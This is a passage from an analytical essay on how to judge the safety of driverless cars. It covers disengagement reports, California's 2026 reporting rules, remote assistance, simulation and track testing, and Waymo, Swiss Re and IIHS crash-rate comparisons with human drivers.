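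Zhao and colleagues point out that disengagement counts can also be too low. Sometimes neither the car nor the driver notices a hazard, nothing happens, and the error goes uncounted. They also argue that drivers can become worse at supervising as the car improves. A driver who has seen the car perform well for months may pay less attention, or may trust it in a situation that calls for a takeover. Disengagements would then fall partly because the driver had stopped catching mistakes.

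Publishing the number gives companies a reason to lower it. They can do this by improving the cars, but also by choosing easier roads, counting fewer events or making drivers reluctant to intervene. Templeton worried about the last of these, since a driver should never hesitate because of a government report. I have found no evidence that a company actually discouraged takeovers,

 but the pressure on them was real. Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* used the 2016 counts, including Waymo's 124 disengagements, to argue against driverless deployment. The companies were inconsistent about the measure themselves. Cruise and Waymo both called the reports misleading, yet Cruise advertised its 2020 average of 28,520 miles in a blog post, as The Robot Report noted, and Waymo (2019) announced a 50% reduction in its own rate.

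### The fallacy of extending the trend

Between 2015 and 2020, Waymo's miles per disengagement grew 24-fold, or about 89% a year. The figure was about 7,900 in 2021 and 19,234 in 2025. If the earlier trend had continued, it would have been about 57,000 in 2021 and 720,000 in 2025.

In 2020, Zhao and colleagues warned against using forecasts of disengagements to decide whether a car is safe. They had earlier fitted software reliability growth models, which predict future failures from the pattern of past ones, to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data. The models forecast disengagements well, and the researchers recommended them for planning future tests.

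They objected partly because disengagements are not the same as hazards, and partly because of software updates. A trend can improve over several years even if some of the updates made the car worse. A safety decision depends on the forecast made just after the latest update, but the model has no information about that update until new failures occur. If the update made the car worse, the first sign may be a surprisingly early failure.

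A forecast based on the disengagement trend could supply the prior for conservative Bayesian inference if someone removed the needless takeovers from the logs and added the hazards that drivers missed. Forecasts made with very high confidence would also need a record of being right, which researchers have rarely checked.

### What the counts can still show

Disengagements are much more informative when one team counts them on a fixed route. In *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics*, Paz, Lai and colleagues (2020) ran a self-driving electric cart that delivered mail at the University of California, San Diego. It made 53 round trips on two routes, each under two kilometers long. One safety driver made every intervention, a second person took notes, and a device on the cart logged each switch between human and automatic control.

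The cart drove itself for 89.9 km, and a human took over every 380 meters on average, or every 106 seconds. Each time, the human drove for about 23 meters. On a map, the interventions clustered around intersections, construction sites and a walkway shared with pedestrians. One cluster came from a row of metal bollards that left the cart 11 cm of clearance on each side.

Engineers can use a map like this to decide what to work on, which a statewide average doesn't let them do. The average distance between interventions still fell from 414 meters in the summer to 283 in the fall, which Paz and colleagues attribute to students returning to campus. The cart, routes and driver were the same, so a change in surroundings alone could apparently cut the figure by almost a third. This is a reason to be cautious when comparing two companies in different cities.

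Dmitri Dolgov, then head of Waymo's self-driving technology, wrote that the company used each disengagement to refine the car and therefore set its reporting thresholds conservatively, according to Automotive Fleet. Recording more disengagements gives a team more to learn from but makes it look worse in a public ranking.

Very poor figures can also be useful to outsiders. In 2017 Mercedes-Benz reported 824 disengagements in about 1,088 miles, or one every 1.3 miles. Nervous drivers may have caused some of these, but the record does not show that the car can operate without a driver.

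Good figures deserve less weight. If an expert thinks there is an even chance that a company's figure would look good however its cars drove, the ceiling derived in the previous section limits the figure's likelihood ratio to 2. Bad figures also lose some weight, because hard roads and cautious drivers can produce them. Nuro's figure fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025, and Consumer Watchdog took this as a sign that Nuro's robotaxis were unfit to deploy. The drop is too large to be luck, but so was Waymo's in 2021. Nuro's drop is a good reason to ask the company what changed.

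### California abandons the measure

California stopped requiring disengagement reports when its new rules took effect on April 28, 2026. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department dropped the requirement because the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". They counted precautionary and routine takeovers along with real failures. The DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* records that commenters had asked for the change, partly to spare companies from reporting routine events.

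The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out what companies must file instead:

| Permit | Reports besides crashes | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Miles, hard braking, system failures that led the driver to take over | Monthly |
| Testing without a driver | Miles, hard braking, immobilizations | Monthly |
| Deployment | Miles, immobilizations, system failures that led a user to take over | Quarterly |

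An immobilization is, roughly, a driverless car getting stuck. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company must normally send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours.

Hard braking leaves companies the least room for interpretation. The rule that the California DMV announced in February 2026 applies when a car brakes at more than 5 meters per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph). Two companies with the same sensor data should get the same count. But the rule covers only testing on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more, so it misses slower city streets and all of Waymo's driving under its deployment permit.

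The definition of a system failure gives companies back some of their old discretion. The DMV defines one as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. A broken sensor clearly qualifies. But if the software misreads a scene and keeps driving with high confidence until the safety driver takes over, a company might argue that nothing malfunctioned, even though such cases may be the ones safety engineers most want to know about.

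The mileage reports are the clearest improvement. IIHS had complained that companies were required to report crashes but not miles driven, and California now requires both from cars in public service.

The DMV gave up disengagement counts as evidence after collecting them for over a decade. The companies that asked for the change stood to gain from it, which is reason for some suspicion. But Zhao and colleagues, who work at universities, had made much the same criticism six years earlier. The DMV's stated reason also concerned what the counts measured, a problem that another ten years of reports would not have fixed.

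### Remote assistance

Neither the old reports nor the new ones in the DMV's 2026 memo count the help that driverless cars receive from remote workers. When a Waymo requests help determining whether a lane is closed and a remote worker answers, the car stays in autonomous mode, so no disengagement occurs under the old definition. If the answer works, the car does not become immobilized either.

Accounts differ on what the staff do. In SAE's terms, a remote assistant advises a car that continues to drive itself, while a remote driver does some or all of the driving. California's rules also define the two roles separately. Zipper describes remote workers across the industry as backup drivers who monitor the cars and occasionally take the controls, which is more than answering questions. Some work in call centers as far away as the Philippines. Zipper also reports that this work is largely unregulated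 and that its full extent is unknown. The automotive journalist Junko Yoshida listed details that companies had not disclosed, including how many robotaxis each worker covers, how the companies choose workers, and how much connection delay they allow.

Missy Cummings argues that a company cannot call its cars safe without disclosing "the nature of human babysitting" involved. She thinks remote help could affect estimates of the driverless system's safety and may have contributed to the stoppages during the San Francisco power cut. Rodney Brooks doubts that a car with remote help is fully driverless, but his doubt has more to do with the timing claim.

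Waymo replied to Cummings's criticism by pointing to an audit of its remote assistance program by TÜV SÜD, a German company that checks safety and regulatory compliance. The auditors concluded that the program followed industry standards for best practice. This is evidence about whether Waymo runs the program well, but it doesn't answer Cummings's question about how much of the safety record depends on remote assistance, because a well-run program could step in once every thousand miles or once every ten.

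This may not matter much for the average claim, because the crash rate measures the cars and remote staff together, and passengers rely on both. It matters more for the expansion claim, because a larger fleet needs either more staff or fewer requests per car, and requests can all arrive at once.

In a hypothetical fleet of 3,000 cars, each car sends staff one question every two hours. If an answer takes 30 seconds, the questions keep about 13 people busy on average. If a power cut leads every car to send a question every five minutes, the same fleet needs 300 people. A company that staffed for ordinary days, even generously, would leave most of its cars waiting.

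Waymo could settle much of the dispute by publishing how often its cars request remote help, how often staff override them, and how long the cars wait for a response on the worst days.

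## Component improvements, simulation and controlled tests

Before a company has driven many miles on public roads, it can present evidence of better components, such as a sensor with a longer range, a detector that misses fewer pedestrians, or a planning program that gets through more simulated junctions. It can also test the whole car in a simulator or on a closed track. This evidence is available early and puts few people at risk, but using it to estimate crash rates requires measuring how the results relate to crashes on the road.

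A driverless car's software traditionally works in stages. Perception turns sensor readings into a list of objects, prediction estimates where each object will go, and planning chooses the car's path. Perception improved most visibly in the 2010s, when engineers adopted deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples. They scored each new detector on public test sets, and the scores kept rising. Optimism also grew, and by 2015 several companies had announced that they would mass-produce driverless cars before 2020, as Feng, Sun and colleagues recall in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*.

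### Why a better detector may not mean a safer car

A hypothetical fleet has 100 crashes in a year. Its engineers then cut the detector's miss rate tenfold on their test set.

| Cause of crash | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Missed an object of a kind in the test set | 8 | 0.8 |
| Missed an object of a kind absent from the test set | 12 | 12 |
| Saw the object but mispredicted its movement | 50 | 50 |
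| Predicted correctly but planned badly | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 92.8 |

The miss rate falls by 90% and the crash rate by 7%. Even a perfect test score could reduce this fleet's crashes by only 8%. In general, if errors that the test set covers cause a share s of crashes, making those errors k times rarer reduces crashes by s × (1 − 1/k).

The forecasters' mistake was understandable, because the same formula gives large gains early on. In a crude car, missed objects might cause 80 of every 100 crashes. The first tenfold reduction in misses leaves 28 crashes, a fall of 72%. The second leaves 20.8, a fall of 26%, and the third leaves 20.1, a fall of 3%. Anyone who extrapolated from the first step would have expected safe cars within a few years. Safety engineers were less persuaded, probably because they work mostly on the causes of the other 20 crashes.

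Detector scores were also a poor guide to which companies were close to driverless service, since everybody's detectors were improving. If 95% of nearly ready companies and 80% of companies that were years away would report improved scores, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 driving system, in simulated town traffic. To remove all perception errors, they bypassed its perception software and gave it the true position and movement of every object. It still crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver.

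The faults the researchers described were in prediction and planning. In one case, the car stopped in a junction on a green light to yield to a car facing a red one, because its prediction software did not account for traffic lights. A better sensor would not have prevented this. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware may be well behind commercial systems, so the factor of 1,000 cannot be used to estimate Waymo's crash rate.

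Ordinary perception scores also ignore the consequences of errors. They can count missing a pedestrian ten meters ahead, which may be fatal, the same as missing a parked car across the street, which may be harmless. *EPSM* (2025) identifies dangerous perception errors that the standard measures miss. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes grading each error by the effort the car would need to avoid a collision. Scores can also overstate the importance of some errors, because the car sees the object a moment later and replans.

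### When redundancy multiplies reliability

Engineers can also add a second sensor, such as lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Suppose a camera system and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and the car brakes if either detects a pedestrian. If the misses are independent, the car will fail to detect only one pedestrian in a million.

Suppose that 5% of each sensor's misses have a cause that affects both sensors, such as a van hiding the pedestrian. The pair then misses about one in 20,000, which is 50 times worse than if the sensors were independent. If each sensor became ten times better and the shared portion stayed at 5%, the pair would improve only tenfold, to one in 200,000, whereas an independent pair would improve a hundredfold.

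Sensors can fail together for many reasons besides a blocked view. Two detectors trained on the same recordings may both fail to recognize a person on an unusual vehicle, and both feed the same planner. A second lidar would not have helped the Waymos that waited for remote workers during the San Francisco power cut. Butler and Finelli's objection to paired programs also applies to paired sensors.

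A car that brakes when either sensor detects something will also have nearly twice as many false alarms as a car with one sensor, and sudden braking can cause a crash from behind. If the car brakes only when both sensors detect something, most false alarms disappear, but it misses a pedestrian whenever either sensor does, or about one time in 500.

### Testing a part by removing it

An improvement in one component becomes good evidence once someone has measured how errors in that component lead the whole system to cause harm. The most direct way to measure this is to remove or degrade the component, run the system through the same situations, and count what goes wrong.

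In an open-loop test, software proposes a path through recorded traffic but never follows it. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car follows the path and has to continue from wherever it ends up, even after a mistake. *SimLingo* (2025), which presents a camera-only driving model, warns that there is no evidence that open-loop results transfer to closed-loop driving. This lack of evidence weakens many claims that a new component improves driving.

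*Lao Siji* (2026), a closed-loop study of the open-source driver-assistance program openpilot, reports how single changes to the software affected its score on a simulated exam of up to 433 scenes. Five rounds of closed-loop training raised the score by 0.142 (± about 0.035), mostly in the first two rounds. The training improved steering, but keeping a safe distance still depended on the original program's estimate of the vehicle ahead and a rule for using that estimate. An engineer who saw only the overall score could have wrongly credited the training with safer braking.

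*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) takes a similar approach outside simulation, disturbing camera and lidar input and recording completion rates and types of failure. Most published tests of this kind use research systems. Companies with cars in public service could run the same tests on their own software, and the results would be much more useful than another detector score.

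### The dispute over cameras and lidar

Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo combines cameras with lidar and radar. Supporters of the camera-only approach argue that people drive by sight and that cheap sensors let companies build many more cars. Supporters of lidar answer that it measures distance directly, works in the dark, and tends to fail for different reasons than cameras do.

Research models have made the camera-only position more plausible. *PRIX* (2025) describes a camera-only model that rivals leading multi-sensor systems, which is decent evidence that a car can score well on average without lidar. But the dispute is mainly about rare cases in which the cameras make an error that lidar would have avoided. If such a case causes one crash in a million miles, a benchmark of a few thousand scenes will probably not contain it.

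*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) comes closer to the right test by comparing, in simulation, driving systems that use cameras, lidar or both while the researchers corrupt the sensor data. The lidar-only system often ran red lights because lidar cannot detect a signal's color. The best system in every condition used both sensors, but how it combined them also mattered. It beat an older system with the same two sensors by 10.5 points when the camera was degraded, 8.5 when the lidar was, and 13.7 when both were. Good software for deciding which sensor to rely on can therefore matter more than adding a second sensor.

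A company could test how much lidar and cameras each matter by replaying its recorded near misses with the lidar data removed, and then with the camera data removed. It would first have to retrain the software for each version, since a system built around lidar would drive badly without it. The extra collisions in each version would then be a fair estimate of what the missing sensor contributes. Comparing Tesla's crash rate with Waymo's would not settle the dispute, because the two companies differ in software, maps and streets as well as sensors.

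### Replaying fatal crashes

Waymo used simulation to study what its software would have done in real fatal crashes. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues looked at all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. They could simulate 72. The rest lacked records or a suitable map, happened on faster roads, or involved no ordinary passenger vehicle that a Waymo could replace.

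An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing that Waymo was the customer. The simulator then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software, starting far enough before the crash for the car to settle into its normal driving. The other vehicle followed its original course and took no action to avoid a collision. The team ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

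Waymo's software avoided all 52 collisions when it replaced the driver whose unexpected move began the crash. When it replaced the driver who had to respond, it avoided 32 of 39 collisions and made four less severe. In the other three, which were unchanged, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, and the 39 responses are a harder test. Many of those 52 drivers had run a red light, turned across traffic or drifted out of their lane, and a car that reliably obeys the rules will not start a crash that way.

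Every case also began with a human error. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that a driverless car may cause kinds of crashes that people do not, and Chandler's old police files cannot include those. A Waymo that drove into closed work zones could still have scored perfectly in the simulation. The simulation also assumed average sensor performance and left out most of the surrounding traffic. It provides fairly good evidence that the software would prevent many human-caused deaths, but weak evidence about how many new deaths the software would cause.

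Some of the original drivers were drunk, and others may have been distracted, so outperforming them was not a demanding test. The same team built a model of a sober driver who is always watching the danger. They compared it with the software in the 16 Chandler conflicts that had required an emergency maneuver, leaving out cases in which the car was hit from behind. The model started each conflict at the speed and position that Waymo's software had chosen, so the comparison covered only the emergency response.

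| | Waymo's software | Attentive-driver model |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented, of 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The software avoided two more of the 16 collisions than the model did, which could easily be luck. The injury figures are more persuasive, because the software left less than half as much injury risk as the model. The standards body SAE published the study in April 2026 (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*), but Scanlon and colleagues had already reported the same injury figures in a 2022 manuscript. Waymo has replaced the software many times since then.

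Such a comparison may be more useful as a routine check. Waymo (2022) says it compared its software with the attentive driver before removing human drivers in Chandler, downtown Phoenix and San Francisco, and has done the same for new software releases since. This partly addresses Koopman's worry about a bad update, at least for the kinds of conflict in the company's collection.

Outsiders still have to trust Waymo's simulator and its model of a good driver. Waymo also cited such a model in its own defense after one of its cars hit a child in Santa Monica. In June, it introduced a successor, developed with Delft University of Technology, that also simulates how a careful driver anticipates trouble (Waymo, 2026). Waymo released the research code for non-commercial use, so researchers can now check whether the modeled driver reacts too slowly, but they cannot test Waymo's driving software in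 the same scenarios themselves.

### Making rare events common

Waymo's replay covered a few dozen crashes that had already happened. The University of Michigan's researchers wanted to estimate an overall crash rate without simulating hundreds of millions of ordinary miles. Their solution is to make other vehicles behave dangerously much more often than in real life, and then correct for it. Over n simulated runs,

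crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ wᵢcᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is the probability of that run's traffic in real life divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens on one lap in 100,000 in real traffic, and the simulator produces it on one lap in ten. Each resulting crash gets a weight of 1/10,000. If the car meets 100 cut-ins in 1,000 laps and crashes in 20 of them, the estimated crash rate is 20 × 1/10,000 ÷ 1,000, or two crashes per million laps. In 1,000 laps of ordinary traffic, the car would almost certainly meet no such cut-in.

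Feng and colleagues trained simulated drivers to choose when to make dangerous maneuvers against the vehicle being tested. On a two-lane highway, estimating the crash rate to within about 30% took 190 million runs with ordinary simulated traffic and about 91,000 with their method. The method's weighted results agreed with those from ordinary traffic.

That agreement is with simulated traffic, so the estimate depends on how realistically the simulated people behave. In Liu and colleagues' virtual town, simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 for human drivers in Michigan's records. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that they adjusted how often the simulated drivers made each kind of error until the pattern of crashes resembled the real one, which partly accounts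 for the match.

The method also uses a model of human driving to estimate which moments are dangerous. But Henry Liu, who leads the Michigan team, told Zipper that about 95% of driverless cars' disengagements and accidents happen in situations that are routine for people. The simulator may do little to speed up the search for such faults, though it can still find them by chance because most of each lap is ordinary traffic. In one roundabout, Autoware froze after another car edged slightly into its way. The team reported the fault, and Autoware's developers fixed it.

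### The driving test at Mcity

Mcity, the university's test center, pairs this simulation with a test that is closer to a human driving exam and covers 14 skills, such as responding to a cut-in or turning left across traffic. The researchers based the cut-in cases on 11,701 real examples and graded them by how hard the car would have to brake. They ran each case three times, and the car failed a skill if it collided even once.

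Autoware passed six of the 14. It handled every traffic light correctly, but hit the pedestrian in 79% of trials where one crossed outside a crosswalk. Its developers could not have learned from a crash rate alone which skills to work on.

The researchers also tested two skills of a Tesla with Full Self-Driving software on the physical track, using a dummy car and a dummy child on robotic platforms. The Tesla passed all ten cases. The team rightly meant this only as a demonstration, because if the cases were a random sample, ten passes would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

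A pass in the full test also depends on a questionable assumption. Part I assumes that a car that passes one case will pass similar cases, and the researchers use this assumption to state how confident they are that the car has a skill. But the roundabout fault appeared only when the two cars were in one particular, subtle position, so a tester could easily have passed the car on every neighboring case.

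### Henry Liu's request

Liu told Zipper in January 2026 that he lacked the information to judge whether Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers. He said Waymo's numbers looked "very good and promising", but he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis and did not have the raw data. He wanted "designed experiments where we can control the situation", including the weather and road conditions. Waymo disputed this and pointed to the crash and location data it publishes.

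Published crash data cannot fully replace an experiment. In the case of Waymo's recall over stopped school buses, road records may show how many buses its cars passed illegally, but outsiders would also need to know how many the cars encountered, in what light, and with which software. A test team could present a car with a stopped bus 300 times while varying the rain, the darkness and the bus's position. If the car stopped every time, the zero-failure rule would put its failure rate below about 1% for that mix of conditions. The team could then run the next software version through the same 300 cases to see whether the update had made the car worse at stopping.

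Such experiments provide the most direct evidence about the failure-mode claim. They can also help with the expansion claim, because a company can test a car in snow before sending it to a snowy city. They provide much weaker evidence about the average claim, because a track holds only a few road users at a time and the results don't show how often each situation comes up in real traffic.

Liu has also called for a national driver's test that self-driving vehicles would have to pass before using public roads, according to Transport Topics' *Expert Proposes Driver’s Test for Autonomous Vehicles*. He has a stake in the idea because he runs a center that develops such tests. This stake is a reason to be careful about who designs and sells a compulsory test, but it does not weaken his argument that road data are collected without controlling important conditions.

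### Tuning to a known test

The main objection to any fixed test is that developers can prepare for it, even without cheating. If engineers fix each failure and rerun the same cases, the score will rise faster than the car's ability in situations outside the test. Scanlon and colleagues warned that judging Waymo's system on the Chandler crashes alone would risk fitting the system to those crashes, and AI benchmark scores are open to the same objection.

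Human driving tests are also predictable, yet they work reasonably well. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) attributes this to long experience with human abilities and to rules on minimum age, supervised instruction and compulsory insurance. An examiner watching a teenager park can assume the teenager knows what a flood or a police cordon is, but can't assume the same of a driving program that parks well.

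Liu and colleagues vary the traffic on every simulated lap, so a developer can't tune a car to one fixed traffic pattern. But a developer with access to the simulator could still tune the car to the way the simulated drivers behave. Testing on secret cases would make such tuning harder. If a car passed 98% of the published cases and 85% of secret ones drawn in the same way, the gap would be a rough measure of the tuning, and regulators should use the 85%. They would also have to keep replacing the secret cases, because each one stops being useful once a developer learns why the car failed it.

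## Crash rates of driverless cars in public service

A fleet in public service encounters each situation as often as it naturally occurs, unlike a car on a test track, so its crash rate is the most direct evidence for or against the claim about average safety. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nearly everything known about driverless crash rates is about Waymo.

Mileage matters because a growing fleet can have more crashes even while its cars get safer. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled while its crash rate per mile fell, according to *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026).

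### How the comparison works

Waymo calculates its crash rates from the reports that NHTSA has required from operators of automated vehicles since 2021 under its Standing General Order. Many of these reports describe trivial contact. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Waymo therefore counts only crashes that injured anyone, inside or outside the Waymo, crashes that set off an airbag, and crashes that caused a serious injury or death. It counts these regardless of who was at fault. Through June 2026, it had about 183 injury crashes in 271.3 million rider-only miles, or 0.67 per million miles.

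The human benchmark comes from state police records and traffic counts for the same areas, and it covers only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Waymo counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves, which avoids the mismatch in Raifman's fatality calculation. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's per-vehicle rate with a human per-crash rate would make Waymo's rate look almost twice as high, relative to the human rate, as it is.

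Waymo then adjusts the benchmark to the streets its cars use. Suppose human drivers do a fifth of their driving downtown, where they have 6 injury crashes per million miles, and the rest in the suburbs, where they have 2. The city's average rate is 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet does three fifths of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2, or 4.4.

The last step corrects for crashes that human drivers don't report. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to police, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68. Without this correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be 74%. The estimate is national, and reporting habits may differ between cities. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes human drivers look a little safer than they are.

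### Waymo's own results

Waymo's researchers published their method in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Their largest peer-reviewed study so far, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and sorts crashes into eleven types. The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since applied the same method to more miles, and Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) covered the latest update in September. The table shows that update's combined results for all five areas. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo published.

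| Type of crash | Expected at human rates | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
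| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

The reduction in injury crashes has hardly changed as the service has grown. It was 80% in the first 7.1 million miles and 82% in both 2026 updates. These figures are cumulative, so the latest still includes the early miles. But Waymo drove more than half of the 271.3 million miles after September 2025, so a marked deterioration in that time would have shown. Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan, said in Waymo's *From the road* (2026) that the consistency across cities strengthens the conclusions. This consistency also modestly supports the expansion claim, though none of the five areas gets much snow.

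### How improbable the serious-injury count is

If Waymo's cars had serious-injury crashes at the benchmark rate, they should have had 58. The probability of three or fewer is

exp(−58) × (1 + 58 + 58²/2 + 58³/6) ≈ 2 × 10⁻²¹

or about one in 450 billion billion. The calculation rules out luck, but not mistakes in the comparison, which are vastly more likely.

Three serious-injury crashes would be compatible with chance, at the usual 5% level, if the true expected number were 7.75 or less. So for chance to explain the low count, the benchmark would have to be about seven and a half times too high, or Waymo would have to have left out roughly 40 such crashes. Waymo may have omitted some, because it marks a case as "unknown" when it can't get the police report in time, but each of those 40 would have left somebody badly hurt or dead.

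It is more certain that there is a reduction than how large it is. The 95% interval for serious injuries, based on only three crashes, runs from an 85% to a 99% reduction. For all injuries, it runs from about 79% to 85%. More miles would narrow these intervals but would not make the comparison fairer.

### Insurance claims

Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims instead. People file these claims against whoever they hold responsible for a crash, so a claim is a rough proxy for a crash that the insured driver caused. Claims are also useful because the injured party decides whether to file one, regardless of what Waymo writes in its crash report.

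Waymo and Swiss Re's first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers, and no bodily injury claims. The second, described in Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024), covered 25.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers.

The second study also partly addresses the objection that Waymo's cars are newer than most, and so have better brakes and warning systems. Waymo's cars still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. These figures imply that the newer human-driven cars had about 14% fewer property damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average car, which explains very little of Waymo's advantage. But liability claims mostly concern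 harm to other people, so the study can't measure how much a newer car's body and airbags protected its own passengers.

Swiss Re's involvement makes the data more credible, since an insurer loses money if it misjudges risk. But Waymo employees co-wrote the study, so it isn't an independent check.

### The Insurance Institute's count

The study by Teoh and colleagues at IIHS is the closest thing to one. They built their own benchmark and decided for themselves which crashes to count. They took 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024, from all companies, and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. Another 241 dropped out, mostly because the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or nothing that deserved the name of a crash had happened. (One car had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.)

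For each of the remaining 736 crashes, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the cases where they didn't. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes and counted each "maybe" as a "yes". Driverless Waymos were involved in 64 of these crashes, over about 50 million miles.

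Waymo's cars had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval, 60% to 75%). Its injury crash rate was 81% lower. For seven of the 64 crashes, there was no record of whether anyone was hurt. If all seven were counted as injury crashes, with no similar adjustment for human drivers, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be 72% lower.

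The pooled human rate gives a lot of weight to Los Angeles, where Waymo drove little in those years. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mix of cities gives an expected 192 crashes instead of 203, and a reduction of 67%. So the mix of cities barely changes the total, although results for individual cities vary widely.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
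|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

The early Austin data are too sparse to show whether Waymo's cars crashed more or less often than human drivers. Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there and had two crashes, while human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. That is compatible with a crash rate anywhere from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times as high. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and in its own comparison, injury crashes there were 84% below the benchmark.

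The San Francisco result is weaker than those in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but probably not due to chance. Cars crashing at the human rate would have had about a 1.4% chance of 25 or fewer crashes. The human rate is also uncertain, because the government's estimate of miles driven in the San Francisco area jumped by 29% in 2024, which lowered the rate. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in reporting, but they did not adjust the estimate.

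IIHS is less independent of Waymo than its funding suggests. Teoh and Kidd had earlier written a checklist for such studies with several of Waymo's safety researchers, including Scanlon, Kusano and Victor. Agreeing on a method in advance is good practice, but it means the two teams could miss the same problems.

### Why the estimates differ

The reductions range from 68% in the IIHS study to 95% for Waymo's serious injuries, partly because the studies count different things. They are largest for severe crashes and for crashes that the driverless car causes. The Waymo car was stationary in 28 of the 64 crashes that IIHS counted, and Teoh and colleagues thought it was, or might have been, the main contributor in only ten. A car that other people hit at low speed will still have police-reportable crashes, but fewer injuries and liability claims.

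The benchmarks differ even more than the outcomes do. This table compares the two sets of injury rates per million miles. The IIHS figures run through 2024 and Waymo's through June 2026.

| Area | IIHS: Waymo | IIHS: human | Waymo's count: Waymo | Waymo's count: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 0.31 | 1.27 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 0.39 | 1.73 | 0.86 | 2.49 |

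Waymo reports an injury crash rate for its own cars about twice as high as the one IIHS reports, because Waymo includes every alleged injury, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS left out cases such as a person who complained of pain and then walked away. IIHS found a larger reduction in injury crashes than Waymo did in both Phoenix (81% against 71%) and Los Angeles (77% against 65%).

In San Francisco, the two rates for human drivers differ by a factor of more than five. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. The remaining factor of 3.6 probably comes mostly from geography, since IIHS averaged over an urban area that includes Oakland and other places outside the city, whereas Waymo weighted its benchmark toward the dense streets where its cars drive. The IIHS rate is therefore probably too low for a fair comparison. It is harder to judge whether Waymo's rate of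 6.71 is too high, but this matters because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 58 serious-injury crashes that Waymo says human drivers would have had.

Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco, counted broadly, is 47% lower than the IIHS human rate even with no correction for unreported crashes. This comparison is deliberately unfair to Waymo, so it limits how much doubts about the correction can weaken the result.

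### A check that needs no mileage

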